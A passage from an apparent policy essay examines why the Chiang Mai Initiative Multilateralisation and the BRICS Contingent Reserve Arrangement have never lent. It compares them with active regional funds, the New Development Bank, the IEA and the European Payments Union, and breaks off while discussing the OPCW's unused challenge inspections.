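In a mutual insurance club, members pay for one another's losses because they expect to have losses of their own. That bargain is weak in the CMIM because Japan and China have little need to borrow from it. Japan can borrow $38.4 billion and China, not counting Hong Kong, $34.2 billion, while Japan's reserves exceed $1 trillion and China's exceed $3 trillion. Their benefit from lending is a calmer region and some influence. South Korea is in between, since it has promised a great deal of money but was also one of the worst-hit countries in 1997.

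The lender also has to set terms. Suppose China told the Philippines to cut its budget. The two countries have a long-running dispute over the South China Sea, and many Filipinos would see the demand as an attempt to gain leverage in it. A Japanese demand would be easier to accept today, but Japan has a wartime history in Southeast Asia. ASEAN governments also have a strong norm against interfering in one another's affairs. The link to the IMF spares the lenders from having to make such demands themselves.

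A lender could do without tough terms if it knew that the borrower was sound. The CMIM's interest premiums show how much it would need to know. At the rates described earlier, a lender earns close to 1 percent of the loan above the market rate over the first six months. Call this gain *g*, let *p* be the probability that the borrower defaults, and let *d* be the share of the loan that the lender then loses. The lender breaks even when

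(1 − *p*)*g* = *pd*, or *p* = *g* / (*g* + *d*).

If a default would cost the lender half the loan, the lender breaks even when the probability of default is 0.01/0.51, or about 2 percent. A central bank that could not tell a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent risk would not know whether the loan was a good one.

Lenders care about more than interest. If calming the crisis were worth an extra 5 percent of the loan to Japan, whether or not the borrower repaid, Japan could accept a default risk of almost 12 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but the example shows why a neighbour may sensibly make a loan that a private bank would refuse, and why the neighbour still needs a decent estimate of the risk.

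Surveillance, the regular examination of a member's economy, is supposed to provide that estimate. Published figures are not enough, as the cases of Thailand and South Korea showed in 1997. Thailand's central bank had committed most of its reserves in forward contracts, which are promises to deliver dollars later, and the headline figure did not include these commitments. South Korea had deposited much of its reserves with the overseas branches of Korean banks, which could not repay the money. Both central banks could spend only a fraction of what investors thought they had.

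Useful surveillance therefore needs information that governments prefer to keep private. A potential borrower may want a strong regional monitor because it would make the IMF less necessary, but still resist sharing its financial data with officials from countries it competes with. Lenders have hesitated too. When ASEAN+3 was setting up AMRO, a Chinese finance ministry official warned against letting it intervene in other countries' internal affairs.

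### AMRO's growth and its limits

AMRO opened in 2011 as a company under Singapore law, an odd legal form for an office meant to examine governments. Its members signed a treaty in October 2014 to make it an international organisation, and the treaty took effect on 9 February 2016. The treaty gave AMRO its own legal standing and gave its staff the usual protections of international officials. These changes made it easier for AMRO to handle confidential data and to tell a member something unwelcome.

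On the tenth anniversary of that change, AMRO's *One Decade. One Region. One Voice for ASEAN+3* (2026) described its growth from a small surveillance unit supporting the CMIM into an independent, professionally run institution. AMRO now also provides technical assistance and policy advice, and it studies digitalisation, ageing populations and climate change. These are reasonable subjects for an economic research office, but AMRO's growth is poor evidence that the CMIM has become more usable, because an office with no loans to supervise has good reason to find other work.

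In its second decade, AMRO plans to deepen its analytical capacity, improve its frameworks and tools, and invest in talent. According to its papers on the CMIM, members are still discussing paid-in capital, more flexible borrowing limits and how far the region could reduce its reliance on the IMF.

Above all, AMRO lacks a track record. The IMF has judged hundreds of borrowers, often badly, and lenders know roughly how far to trust its approval. AMRO has never recommended a real loan and then seen the borrower repay it. Test runs can improve its procedures, but they can't show that it would give an honest warning about a member that pays part of its budget. Gray found that organisations with more autonomous staff are more active, but AMRO has autonomy only over its advice, and the deputies decide by vote.

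The CRA has even less information for judging a borrower. Its treaty allows members to create a secretariat or a surveillance unit later, but they have created neither. A CRA lender would have to rely on the IMF's work, what the borrower told it, or its own analysts.

### The CRA's founders and its central banks

Paulo Nogueira Batista, a Brazilian economist, has given the fullest insider account of why the CRA has done so little. He represented Brazil and several other countries on the IMF's board from 2007 to 2015, took part in the two years of talks that produced the CRA, and then became a vice-president of the BRICS development bank.

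According to an account in *Evaluating the BRICS Financing Mechanisms*, the BRICS countries worked to reform the IMF and the World Bank after the 2008 crisis, and the United States and Europe said they wanted reform too. By 2011 or 2012, the BRICS governments had concluded that the Americans, and especially the Europeans, would follow through only partly or not at all. They then discreetly began to plan their own fund and bank while remaining in the existing ones.

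The leaders made that decision, but their central banks had to provide the reserves and settled the technical details. Batista blames the central banks' "excessively conservative mind set" for slowing both the negotiations and what came afterwards. In 2023 he said the five central banks had "frozen" the CRA. He said it was still small and full of restrictions and safeguards, lacked the surveillance unit its founders had foreseen, and had carried out only test runs.

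He exempts China's central bank from this criticism. In his view, Brazil's was probably the worst in making the arrangement inflexible, and South Africa's was not far behind. He finds South Africa's position very strange because he thinks it is the only founding member that could conceivably need the money.

Batista was on one side of these arguments, so his account of his opponents' motives needs some caution. It also seems to conflict with the earlier interview, in which Igo quotes him as calling the CRA "fully operational", with all the technical details in place. He presumably meant that the central banks had finished the paperwork. If so, the two statements are compatible, and the CRA's operators did what the treaty required of them and then stopped.

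None of the five central banks appears to have answered him in public. They would probably say that a central bank holds reserves to protect its own currency, and that its governor will be held responsible if a loan to another country goes bad. Insisting on safeguards before lending to a government in trouble is part of a central banker's job. After 2022, any dollar swap involving Russia also risked breaching American sanctions. These reasons explain the caution about lending better than they explain the missing surveillance unit, since a cautious lender should want one.

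The closest thing to an official account is the joint statement that the central bank governors issue with their finance ministers. BRICS Africa Channel's *Outcomes of the BRICS Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2024), which summarizes the October 2024 statement, describes the CRA as continuing "to provide financial support during crises", although it had never provided any. It also mentions planned amendments to make the CRA more flexible and inclusive, which suggests that the officials knew something was wrong.

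The CRA's voting rules are not the obstacle to borrowing. Members divide 5 percent of the votes equally and the rest in proportion to the money they have promised, which gives China just under 40 percent, Brazil, Russia and India 18.1 percent each, and South Africa 5.75 percent. A loan needs a simple majority of the lenders' votes. Brazil, Russia and India could together approve a loan to South Africa without China, and China could approve it with any one of them. If Brazil had already borrowed and dropped out as a lender, China could approve the loan alone. This majority is easier to reach than the two-thirds the CMIM requires, but South Africa still went to the IMF in 2020.

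But the officials who cast those votes normally come from the central banks, and bigger changes to the CRA need consensus in a council of ministers and governors, so any one country can block them.

### Letting in new members

BRICS has more than doubled in size since 2023, but the CRA still has its original five members. In July 2025, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) welcomed a consensus among technical officials on a revised treaty and regulations. The revisions would improve risk management and allow payment in additional currencies, which could help with the sanctions problem. BRICS leaders also said they were "committed" to bringing interested new BRICS members into the CRA, on a voluntary basis and according to each country's circumstances.

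Foreign ministers repeated that commitment in almost the same words in May 2026, according to News On AIR's *BRICS members reiterate commitment to promote accountable international & multilateral system* (2026). The finance ministers and central bank governors sounded less eager when they met in Mumbai that September. Daily Excelsior's *BRICS finance chiefs push for deeper financial cooperation; IMF, World Bank reforms* (2026) reports that members would work on a new test run and "consider" admitting others. The wording is a news agency's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence, but Batista's account would predict this kind of difference between politicians who announce the CRA and officials who have to fund it.

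Two days after the Mumbai meeting, the leaders adopted a declaration in New Delhi that mentions amendments to make the CRA more flexible and responsive in a crisis, according to Financial Express' *BRICS Bank to expand with new members, resources*. Reports of the two meetings don't mention any new country that the CRA has admitted or a date for admitting one. The BRICS development bank, by contrast, has admitted six countries in addition to its five founders.

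Expansion would change who is likely to borrow. Among the newer BRICS members, Ethiopia stopped paying its international bondholders in 2023, and both Ethiopia and Egypt have borrowed heavily from the IMF, so they have much more reason to want the CRA's money than China or India does. The United Arab Emirates could be a useful lender. Iran is under American sanctions and could hardly take part in dollar swaps. A central bank that hesitated to lend to South Africa will be somewhat alarmed by this list, and would have little to reassure it without a surveillance unit.

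China takes over the BRICS chairmanship in 2027, according to *Finance chiefs at BRICS push cross-border payments, local currency settlements* in The New Indian Express. Its term will partly test Batista's claim that China's central bank was the exception. If he is right, China should push for new members or a surveillance unit, and any resistance should come from the other countries. Delay alone would prove little, because China can't force a decision through. China's central bank also has bilateral swap lines with several of these countries, where it sets the terms without consulting anyone, so it may be satisfied with the CRA without needing it to grow.

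### Why found a body and leave it idle?

Political scientists have offered several motives for founding a body that its members do not then use, including putting pressure on an existing institution. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe how a coalition that is unhappy with an institution can press for change inside it, threaten to leave, move its business to another body, or create a new one. A rival fund founded by emerging economies might then serve its purpose without making a loan, if the IMF gives those countries more votes to keep them from leaving.

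The CRA's founding fits this well. Batista says the BRICS governments turned to new institutions when IMF reform stalled. The IMF's members had agreed in 2010 to shift voting power towards emerging economies, but the US Congress held up the change for five years. The BRICS leaders signed the CRA treaty in July 2014, it took effect in July 2015, and Congress approved the IMF reform that December. Batista dates the CRA's loss of momentum to about 2015.

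The dates are suggestive, but I would not want to hang the whole explanation on them.

Batista also blames tension between China and India, Russia's break with the West over Crimea, and political turmoil in Brazil, all of which occurred in the same period. Congress may have been more worried by the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a larger Chinese-led lender that Britain and Germany had agreed to join in early 2015.

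The CRA is also an odd way to threaten the IMF, because a member needs an IMF programme to borrow most of its limit. Batista recalls real concern in Washington at first, which faded as officials there sensed that the project was not progressing. The BRICS countries still want more votes at the IMF, and asked for them again in both 2025 and 2026. If they had valued the CRA as leverage for getting those votes, they would probably have spent the intervening decade making it look like a serious threat.

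The bargaining theory explains the failed Asian Monetary Fund better than it explains the arrangements that followed, including the CMIM. Ministers presented the Chiang Mai swaps as a supplement to the IMF, which posed little threat to it. If members had mainly wanted leverage over the IMF, they might have slowed work on the regional arrangement after the IMF raised China's and South Korea's quotas in 2006. Instead, they enlarged it in 2009 and again in 2012.

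A second motive may be symbolic. Leaders may want to show their voters, or the United States, that their region or group can act together, and promising to lend is an easy way to do so. Founders with this motive would probably care about what people can see, such as the headline total, the signing ceremony and their own rank, and neglect dull matters such as data and operating manuals.

The CRA looks largely symbolic, with a round total of 100 billion dollars and no staff. A symbolic fund also suits a group whose members disagree about the group's purpose, because they can all take pride in the fund without deciding what it is for. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) finds no consensus among the four original members on what BRICS stands for. Brazil and India see it mainly as an economic project, while China and Russia see it in more geopolitical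 terms. But the central banks have held test runs and negotiated a revised treaty, which is more work than a purely symbolic fund would need.

In the CMIM, the struggle over equal shares and the doubling of a total that nobody had used both look symbolic. But members have also paid for a permanent staff at AMRO, rehearsed loans sixteen times and argued for years over clauses that few voters will ever hear about, so some of them evidently want the arrangement to work.

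The third explanation is that governments build for the crisis they have just been through and lose interest once it passes. The CMIM's history fits this. Ministers proposed a regional fund in 1997, enlarged the planned pool in early 2009, doubled it during the euro crisis in 2012, and sped up the Rapid Financing Facility during the energy shock of 2026. Between crises, governments were slow to sign. The CRA fits less well because its founders began planning in 2012, well after the worst of the global crisis, although several of them suffered heavy capital outflows in 2013 during the talks.

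Fading urgency can explain why a body remains half-finished, but not why members ignored it when the next crisis came, as several did in 2020. The split between founders and operators explains that better. Leaders can found a fund for any of these reasons, but central banks will still run it according to their own view of the risks.

The IMF's members are reviewing its quotas again, and each possible motive for the CRA implies a different prediction about what happens next. On the bargaining theory, BRICS work on the CRA should slacken soon after any agreement to shift quotas substantially towards emerging economies. If the review fails, the CRA's members should add money, loosen its link to the IMF and hire staff. On the symbolic theory, the outcome of the review should make little difference, and summit declarations will keep welcoming progress. If governments respond mainly to crises,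 activity on the CRA should follow currency markets rather than the IMF's calendar.

If CMIM members paid in capital, it would show that they are serious about the arrangement, because billions of dollars is too much to hand over as a gesture. Doing so in a year without a crisis would also count against the idea that only crises move them to act. If they agreed to create a legal entity but gave it only a token amount of capital, it would still be unclear whether they are serious.

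### Bodies that stalled after signature

The CMIM and the CRA at least reached the point where a member could apply. Other bodies held a signing ceremony but never reached that point, or barely got past it.

The closest precedent is the Financial Support Fund of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. Oil prices had quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and oil importers needed to finance large deficits. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, proposed a joint fund in November 1974, and OECD governments signed the agreement in April 1975. The fund was to have about 25 billion dollars, a very large sum at the time, and lend to members that had made reasonable use of other sources of finance. A two-thirds vote would have been enough to approve a loan within a member's quota, with stricter majorities for larger loans.

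The OECD fund's agreement could take effect only when countries holding 90 percent of the quotas had ratified it. The United States held more than a quarter, so the fund could not open without it. Congress never approved American membership, even though an American official had proposed the fund. The emergency also seemed to be passing, because commercial banks were taking deposits from oil exporters and lending the money to importers. But the need remained, and Britain had to borrow 3.9 billion dollars from the IMF after its sterling crisis in 1976. By the earlier test, the fund was "unable to act". Fading urgency explains its failure better than it explains the CMIM's or the CRA's.

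The Bank of the South got slightly further. Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, promoted it as a South American alternative to the World Bank and the IMF, and seven presidents signed its founding agreement in September 2009. They planned an authorised capital of $20 billion, starting with $7 billion, of which Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela would each provide $2 billion. The agreement took effect in 2012 among the countries that had ratified it. Brazil, the largest economy, never ratified it, because it already had a national development bank with far more money and had little reason to put its credit behind loans that Venezuela would help direct. Venezuela's economy then collapsed, and the bank never made a loan.

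INSTEX (Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges) was a company owned by governments, not an international organisation. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set it up in Paris in January 2019, after the United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. It was meant to let European firms trade with Iran without sending money across the border. Suppose a German company sold medicine to an Iranian hospital, and a French company bought pistachios from an Iranian farmer. Through INSTEX, the French buyer would pay the German seller, and a counterpart company in Iran would arrange for the hospital to pay the farmer.

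INSTEX could work only if trade ran in both directions, but Iran sold little to Europe because oil was in practice excluded. Many European firms also had far more business in America than in Iran, and would not risk it to use a new payment channel. More European governments bought shares in INSTEX, but this did not make those firms more willing to use it. It completed one transaction, an export of medical goods in March 2020. The European owners accused Iran of blocking further deals, while Iran complained that the channel had never delivered the promised trade. The shareholders decided to close it in March 2023.

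## What the bodies that are used have in common

South Korea, South Africa and Laos each got through a crisis without borrowing from their regional arrangement, but governments elsewhere borrow from theirs fairly often. The Arab Monetary Fund (2025) alone reports 204 loans since 1978. Three other funds with much the same purpose as the CMIM and the CRA have lent: the Latin American Reserve Fund (FLAR, from its Spanish name), the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), and the Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development, which belongs to Russia and five other former Soviet republics.

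The table compares their records in rounded figures. The speeds come from single cases or are typical times, and they are measured from different starting points, so they give only a rough idea of how long a borrower waits.

| | Arab Monetary Fund | FLAR | Eurasian Fund | ESM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1976 | 1978, as the Andean Reserve Fund | 2009 | 2012 |
| Money paid in | $3.5 billion | About $3 billion | $8.5 billion committed, part in cash and part in notes payable on demand | About €80 billion |
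| Loans | 204 to 14 countries, about $13 billion | Around 50, roughly $10 billion | Around ten crisis loans, over $5 billion, mostly to Belarus | Three countries, about €110 billion |
| Conditions | None on the smallest loan, a reform programme for larger ones | Review of the borrower's plans, and advice | Agreed reforms, with payment in instalments | Strict, though limited to banking for Spain |
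| Speed | Morocco, 2024: 14 days from signing to payment | Usually about a month | Belarus, 2011: under three weeks from approval to first payment | Greece, 2015: six weeks from request to payment; Cyprus, 2012–13: over ten months |
| Time to repay | Three to five years | Usually up to three years | Ten years, or twenty for poorer members | Well over ten years |
| Repayment | Four countries in arrears, owing about $1.1 billion | Borrowers kept paying in the 1980s debt crisis | Depends heavily on one debtor, Belarus | No missed payments; Spain has repaid part early |

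### What the loans are worth

The Arab fund's loans average about 64 million dollars, tiny by IMF standards. Its smallest type of loan, the automatic loan, requires no reform programme. A member can borrow up to 75 percent of what it has paid into the fund in convertible currency, and has three years to repay. Morocco signed for one on 4 November 2024 and received about 110 million dollars two weeks later.

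That loan equalled 69 percent of Morocco's own paid-in share. If Morocco had never joined, it could have kept the whole share in its reserves and had more to spend. The automatic loan therefore only gives a member quick access to money it has already paid in. To borrow more, a member has to agree a programme lasting at least a year. It can then raise its total borrowing to 175 percent of its share, which is 75 percent more than it paid in. Counting loans therefore overstates the protection the Arab fund provides.

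Small loans are easy to approve because other members risk little when a borrower takes out less than it put in, so they have little to argue about. The fund met every request it received in 2024 and paid out about 520 million dollars that year, in one new loan and four instalments of older ones. Almost half of the money went to Egypt.

The fund's repayment record is mixed. Somalia stopped paying in 1984 and now owes four times as much in interest as in principal. Syria, Yemen and Sudan have also fallen behind, and overdue instalments equal about a third of the fund's outstanding loans. The fund can absorb these losses because it has built up reserves worth about twice the arrears. In the CMIM, each central bank would bear its share of a default on its own books and have to explain the loss at home.

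Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela founded FLAR after trying the idea in a smaller Andean fund. FLAR's founding treaty, the *Convenio Constitutivo* (2023), describes that earlier fund as a valuable support to its members. All five founders have borrowed from FLAR at some point, so each has a reason to treat the others well. FLAR lends larger amounts than the Arab fund and comments on the borrower's policies without dictating them. In a typical case, described in Q Costa Rica's *Costa Rica’s Central Bank Gets US$1 Billion Credit Line*, the central bank asked for the credit line in June to relieve pressure in the local dollar market. FLAR approved of the bank's policies but stressed that the country urgently needed to cut its budget deficit.

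The Eurasian fund and the ESM set stricter conditions. Belarus never received the last $440 million of its $3 billion loan from 2011 because it had not carried out the agreed reforms. Greece accepted pension cuts and tax increases in return for its ESM loan in 2015, a few weeks after its voters had rejected similar terms in a referendum.

### Whether the borrowers had anywhere else to go

Perhaps these funds lend only because their members have no alternative. No country in the Arab fund, FLAR or the Eurasian fund has a standing swap line with the Federal Reserve, while the Federal Reserve has twice offered temporary ones to South Korea and Singapore. On this view, the design of a fund hardly matters, because members will use it if they are desperate and ignore it if the Federal Reserve will help them.

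Belarus and Tunisia both fit this pattern. Belarus asked the IMF for a loan in 2011, failed to reach an agreement, and borrowed from the Eurasian fund instead. Tunisia drew a small instalment from the Arab fund in July 2024, after its president had rejected the terms of a much larger IMF loan.

Most of the other borrowers had an alternative and were already using it. Morocco had a 5 billion dollar Flexible Credit Line from the IMF, approved in 2023, when it took its automatic loan. Egypt and Jordan were both in IMF programmes while they drew on the Arab fund. Ecuador, a founder of FLAR and one of its most frequent borrowers, is in a 48-month IMF programme, and IMF staff agreed in March to recommend a further payment of about 394 million dollars (IMF, 2026). Costa Rica has also borrowed from both FLAR and the IMF, and had received 1.6 billion dollars under its main IMF programme by June 2024,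 according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Receives IMF Approval for $500 Million After Economic Reforms* (2024).

So the IMF does not displace these regional funds. Their members use them to borrow more or to get a loan sooner. The Arab fund encourages this by designing its reform programmes to fit with what a borrower has promised other lenders. The Federal Reserve is more likely to displace regional funds, because it lends dollars without conditions and in amounts that leave little for them to add. The lack of an outside option therefore explains part of the contrast with South Korea and Singapore, but very little of the contrast with poorer CMIM members.

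Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Brunei and Vietnam have never had a Federal Reserve line either. Brunei is rich in oil, and Cambodia and Vietnam have had no obvious emergency since the CMIM began, so Laos and Myanmar are the useful cases. Both needed help but did not borrow from the CMIM.

Tajikistan is a good comparison for Laos because both are poor and landlocked, with a much larger neighbour as their main creditor. In 2010 Tajikistan borrowed 70 million dollars from the Eurasian fund while it also had an IMF programme. Laos could borrow more, about 120 million dollars, from the CMIM without an IMF programme, so a low limit can't be the whole reason it stayed away. But Tajikistan had twenty years to repay, an average of 3.5 million dollars of principal a year, at a very low interest rate. Laos would have to repay the full 120 million within two years and pay interest at a premium over the market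 rate. Laos was already postponing its debt payments, so only a loan on terms like Tajikistan's would have helped it much.

The Tajik loan was also partly a gift, and Russia paid for most of it. Russia wanted influence in Central Asia and was willing to spend money on it through a common fund. China has similar reasons to help Laos, but it can postpone Laos's debt payments directly, without asking Japan or anyone else to vote.

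### Features that the active funds share

Countries will borrow from a fund even when its conditions are strict. The ESM has lent far more than the other three combined, under the strictest conditions. Its borrowers accepted them because the loans were very large, with low interest rates and long repayment periods. Countries will also accept slow loans, as Cyprus did. Speed and light conditions seem to matter more when the amount is small, since a finance minister is unlikely to spend six months negotiating for 60 million dollars.

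All four active funds have money that members have already handed over or must hand over on demand, which the CMIM and the CRA lack. This is encouraging for the ASEAN+3 governments that want to add paid-in capital. However, members used the 1977 ASEAN swap arrangement five times even though it had neither a common fund nor its own staff. The amounts were small and the members asked few questions. The Federal Reserve's swap lines have no paid-in capital behind them either. Paying in capital in advance is therefore one of several ways to assure borrowers that the money will come.

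The staff of the active funds also have the track record that AMRO lacks. A country that approaches FLAR can look at dozens of earlier decisions to see how it is likely to be treated. AMRO could gain some of this experience second-hand. In October 2025 it signed a three-year agreement with the Arab Monetary Fund that covers joint research and staff exchanges (AMRO, 2025).

A shared willingness to borrow appears to matter less than one might expect. FLAR resembles a mutual insurance club, but other funds lend even though Saudi Arabia, Russia and Germany, which help finance them, are unlikely ever to borrow from them. Japan and China could also finance loans without borrowing themselves, but they would have to agree with each other, whereas borrowers from the Eurasian fund know that Russia's opinion is the one that counts.

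The active funds differ most clearly from the idle ones in how long they give borrowers to repay. Each active fund usually allows years, while a CMIM or CRA loan without an IMF programme lasts two years at most, even with every renewal. A six-month loan suits a panic that will pass once the central bank shows it has dollars, but not a fall in export prices, a drought or excessive government borrowing, which are the usual reasons countries ask regional funds for money. Similarly, the IMF's Short-Term Liquidity Facility was less popular than its longer-term replacement.

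Six cases are too few to show which of these features causes a body to be used, because the features tend to occur together. A fund with paid-in money usually has staff and can lend for longer. The members' circumstances also differ. The Arab fund has 22 members, several of which are poor, at war or dependent on a single export, so at least one is nearly always short of foreign currency.

A rough calculation shows how much of the CMIM's idleness this could explain. The Arab fund's members have belonged to it for about 1,000 country-years since 1978 and have borrowed about once in every five. The CMIM's thirteen countries have accumulated about 200 country-years. At the Arab rate they would have taken about 40 loans. East Asian governments have much larger reserves, so suppose they needed help only a tenth as often. We would then expect about four loans. If loans came independently of one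 another, the chance of seeing none would be

*e*⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02, or 2 percent.

Crises come in clusters, so a long quiet spell is more likely than calculated here. The calculation also uses the Arab fund's small, easily obtained loans to measure need. Still, demand would have to be very low to explain the CMIM's record by itself.

### Two institutions from one summit

In Fortaleza in July 2014, the BRICS leaders signed both the CRA treaty and an agreement to create the New Development Bank, which finances infrastructure and sustainable development in its member countries. The bank opened in Shanghai in 2015 and approved its first loans in 2016. While the CRA has approved nothing, the bank has since approved more than a hundred projects worth over 30 billion dollars.

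The two institutions are a useful comparison because they had the same founders, the same founding date and much of the same political rhetoric. Distrust between China and India, or a fondness for symbolic announcements, does not explain why one has a large loan book and the other has none, though it could explain why both failed or why both succeeded.

They differ most in the demand for their money. A member always has a railway or a water system to finance, so the bank can lend in good years and bad. Members don't have to admit to a crisis to borrow, and their ministers can take public credit for the finished project. Staff learn from each loan, interest covers their salaries, and investors who buy the bank's bonds have a lending record to study. The founders also agreed to pay in 10 billion dollars, divided equally.

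The two also answer to different officials. Russia's finance minister chaired the bank's annual meeting in Moscow on 15 May 2026, where the governors approved the 2025 accounts and gave guidance on new members and a strategy for 2027 to 2031 (Brasil 247, *NDB aprova contas de 2025 e define expansão estratégica em reunião anual*, 2026). India's finance minister will chair the next meeting. Finance ministries usually have projects they want to pay for, while the CRA depends mainly on central banks, which would rather keep their reserves.

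In 2020 the bank also lent in an emergency. It approved a 1 billion dollar pandemic loan for South Africa in June, a month before the IMF approved one of 4.3 billion, and made similar loans to the other founders. South Africa borrowed from one of the two Fortaleza institutions but did not use the one designed for emergencies. The loan helped pay for health care and social support, for which a six-month currency swap would have been poorly suited. But South Africa also already knew the bank's staff, who had been processing its loan applications for years.

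The bank's success suggests that a body which waits for a crisis should have some regular business with the same governments, preferably business that requires the same skills. It does not mean that every emergency fund should finance long-term projects such as railways, because a fund that ties up its money for thirty years can't lend it in a panic.

### Useful without its original function

In half a century, the International Energy Agency (IEA) has never used its best-known emergency power. Oil-importing countries founded it in November 1974, after Arab producers cut off supplies to the United States and several other countries. Under the founding agreement, if the group's supply fell by at least 7 percent, members would restrain demand, draw on their stocks and share the remaining oil by a formula. A country with more oil than its allotted share would have to give some to those with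 less.

The International Energy Agency never used its oil-sharing scheme. The Iranian revolution of 1979 drove up oil prices enormously, but the supply shortfall for member countries as a whole stayed below the 7 percent threshold for activating it. The threshold measured only lost supply, while most of the damage came from higher prices as frightened buyers bid against one another and filled their tanks.

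In 1984 the members agreed that they could release stocks together in disruptions below the 7 percent threshold. They did so in 1991 during the Gulf War, in 2005 after Hurricane Katrina, in 2011 during the war in Libya, and twice in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The second release in 2022 was 120 million barrels.

A stock release requires much less of governments than sharing does. Each government sells oil it already owns, or lets its companies hold smaller stocks, and the extra supply lowers the price for everybody. No country has to apply for help, so there is no stigma and no vote on who deserves it. Governments have some incentive to leave the selling to others, so the agency agrees on each member's contribution beforehand.

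The original agreement made this possible because it also required members to hold emergency stocks, now at least 90 days of net imports. In ordinary years, the agency checked those stocks, collected data and published reports on the oil market. When governments wanted a different emergency tool, they had the oil and knew how much there was. A fund has no exact equivalent, because Japan selling dollars from its reserves does little for the Philippines. But the designer of any emergency body can ask which parts would still be valuable if the main mechanism proved too cumbersome to use.

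The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) had a successful financial mechanism of its own. From 1950 to 1958 its members settled their trade through the European Payments Union. Every month the union added up what each country owed the others and was owed by them, and cancelled what it could. If France owed Belgium 50 million dollars, Belgium owed Italy 50 million, and Italy owed France 50 million, the union would cancel all three debts and none of the countries would need any dollars. A country with a remaining deficit paid part of it in gold or dollars and automatically received credit for the rest, up to a quota.

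Because every member took part every month, nobody could read borrowing as a sign of weakness. West Germany used up its quota within months and needed a special loan with conditions, but it negotiated with officials who already had its monthly figures. The union closed when European currencies became convertible and governments no longer needed it.

The OEEC itself nearly ran out of work at about the same time. Gray recounts that its members tried and failed to negotiate a European free trade area, then converted the organisation into the OECD, with the United States and Canada as full members. Gray concludes that a wider range of work makes an organisation less dependent on any one mission.

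This is sensible advice for keeping an organisation alive, but it does not revive an idle function. The OECD was a thriving forum in 1975 when its members signed the agreement for a Financial Support Fund that never opened. AMRO could likewise become an excellent research institute while the CMIM still lends nothing. In 2025, AMRO visited eleven economies for its annual consultations and produced more than 100 publications and outreach products, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

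One of AMRO's newer activities is closer to lending. In a pilot lasting up to three years, it is helping Cambodia's finance ministry raise more revenue, starting with tax incentives and non-tax income. ASEAN+3 ministers have said they may later turn this kind of programme into a financial instrument. Small reform loans to Cambodia or Laos, which would be trivial sums for Japan and China, would give AMRO regular borrowers and let the lenders learn whether its judgement was good.

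### What a rehearsal can show

For now, the CMIM's members rehearse using it but do not borrow from it. In sixteen test runs, according to AMRO, they have practised activation, decision-making and the transfer of funds, and in the latest they also practised deciding to pay in currencies other than the dollar. The seventeenth is to involve real transfers and use the Stability Facility's de-linked portion.

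Rehearsals are good at finding dull faults. An official may lack the authority to sign, a bank account number may be out of date, or two central banks may have read the same clause differently. Such faults matter in an arrangement that assembles one loan from thirteen swaps. If each swap has a 99 percent chance of settling on the right day, and failures are independent, the chance that all thirteen do is

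0.99¹³ ≈ 0.88.

So in about one case in eight, the borrower would be missing part of its money. If practice makes each swap 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that the full loan arrives on time rises to almost 99 percent. A test with real money is better than a paper exercise, which can skip the payment systems, accountants and lawyers.

Practice runs are much less useful for finding out whether lenders would pay in a panic, because everyone in a test knows that the money is coming back and that the borrower is not in trouble. If lenders refuse, it will be because they are all frightened at the same time, which the calculation above leaves out.

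The exercise also leaves out the borrower's reluctance. The country playing the borrower has volunteered or taken its turn, so investors learn nothing from its request. A real applicant has to decide whether to reveal a problem, and the CMIM has had no applicants. Even after sixteen successful tests, the arrangement could work perfectly and still never receive a request.

Members could make the tests harder by holding one without warning, having a large lender drop out halfway through, or giving the deputies a borrower whose figures are inconsistent to see whether they turn it down. Publishing the time from request to payment would give investors and finance ministries some evidence of how quickly the body can pay.

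Real transfers might also reduce stigma if they became routine. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York carries out small test transactions with foreign central banks, and nobody takes them as a sign of distress. If every CMIM member drew a modest sum each year on a fixed schedule and repaid it, a small drawing would not signal trouble, as in the European Payments Union. A country in the early stages of trouble could then draw a little more than usual before its problems became obvious. The seventeenth test is planned as a single exercise, so it could show that the transfers work without reducing the stigma of requesting them.

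## Why inspection bodies leave their strongest powers unused

A loan that every CMIM member took on a fixed schedule would carry little stigma, and routine international inspections have worked on the same principle for decades. Inspectors visit a site because it is due for a visit, not because anyone has accused the government of anything. Several bodies also have a stronger power, the challenge inspection, in which inspectors go to a site because one member has accused another of breaking the rules. Bodies with both powers carry out routine inspections constantly but hardly ever use challenge inspections.

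In a routine inspection, a government lists its chemical plants or nuclear material, and inspectors check the list by reading records, weighing material and taking samples. A government that wanted to make a nerve agent in secret would presumably use a building it had left off the list. Inspectors have the stronger power to inspect undeclared sites because without it they mostly check the sites least likely to hide anything.

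Four bodies have a power of this kind, under different names and with different rules for starting it.

| Body | Strongest power | Who can start it | What can stop it | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons organisation | Challenge inspection | Any member | Three-quarters of the council voting against | None on the public record |
| Nuclear energy agency | Special inspection | The agency, or a state that invites it | Refusal by the inspected state | Romania 1992; North Korea 1993, refused |
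| Nuclear test-ban organisation | On-site inspection | Any member, once the treaty is in force | Fewer than 30 of 51 council votes in favour | None possible yet |
| Humanitarian fact-finding commission | Formal enquiry | A state that accepts its authority | Lack of consent | None; two informal missions |

### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It inspected industrial sites 200 times in 39 countries in 2025, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these inspections, 11 were at facilities that handle the most dangerous chemicals and 130 were at ordinary factories that a government might convert to make weapons. The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned in March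 that rising travel costs and poor security might keep it from finishing the 2026 plan.

In 29 years, no request for a challenge inspection has appeared on the public record. The approval rules favour the accuser, so they can't be the reason. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. A CMIM borrower, by contrast, needs two-thirds of the votes in its favour. The accused government may cover equipment unrelated to the charge, but it has no right to refuse the visit.

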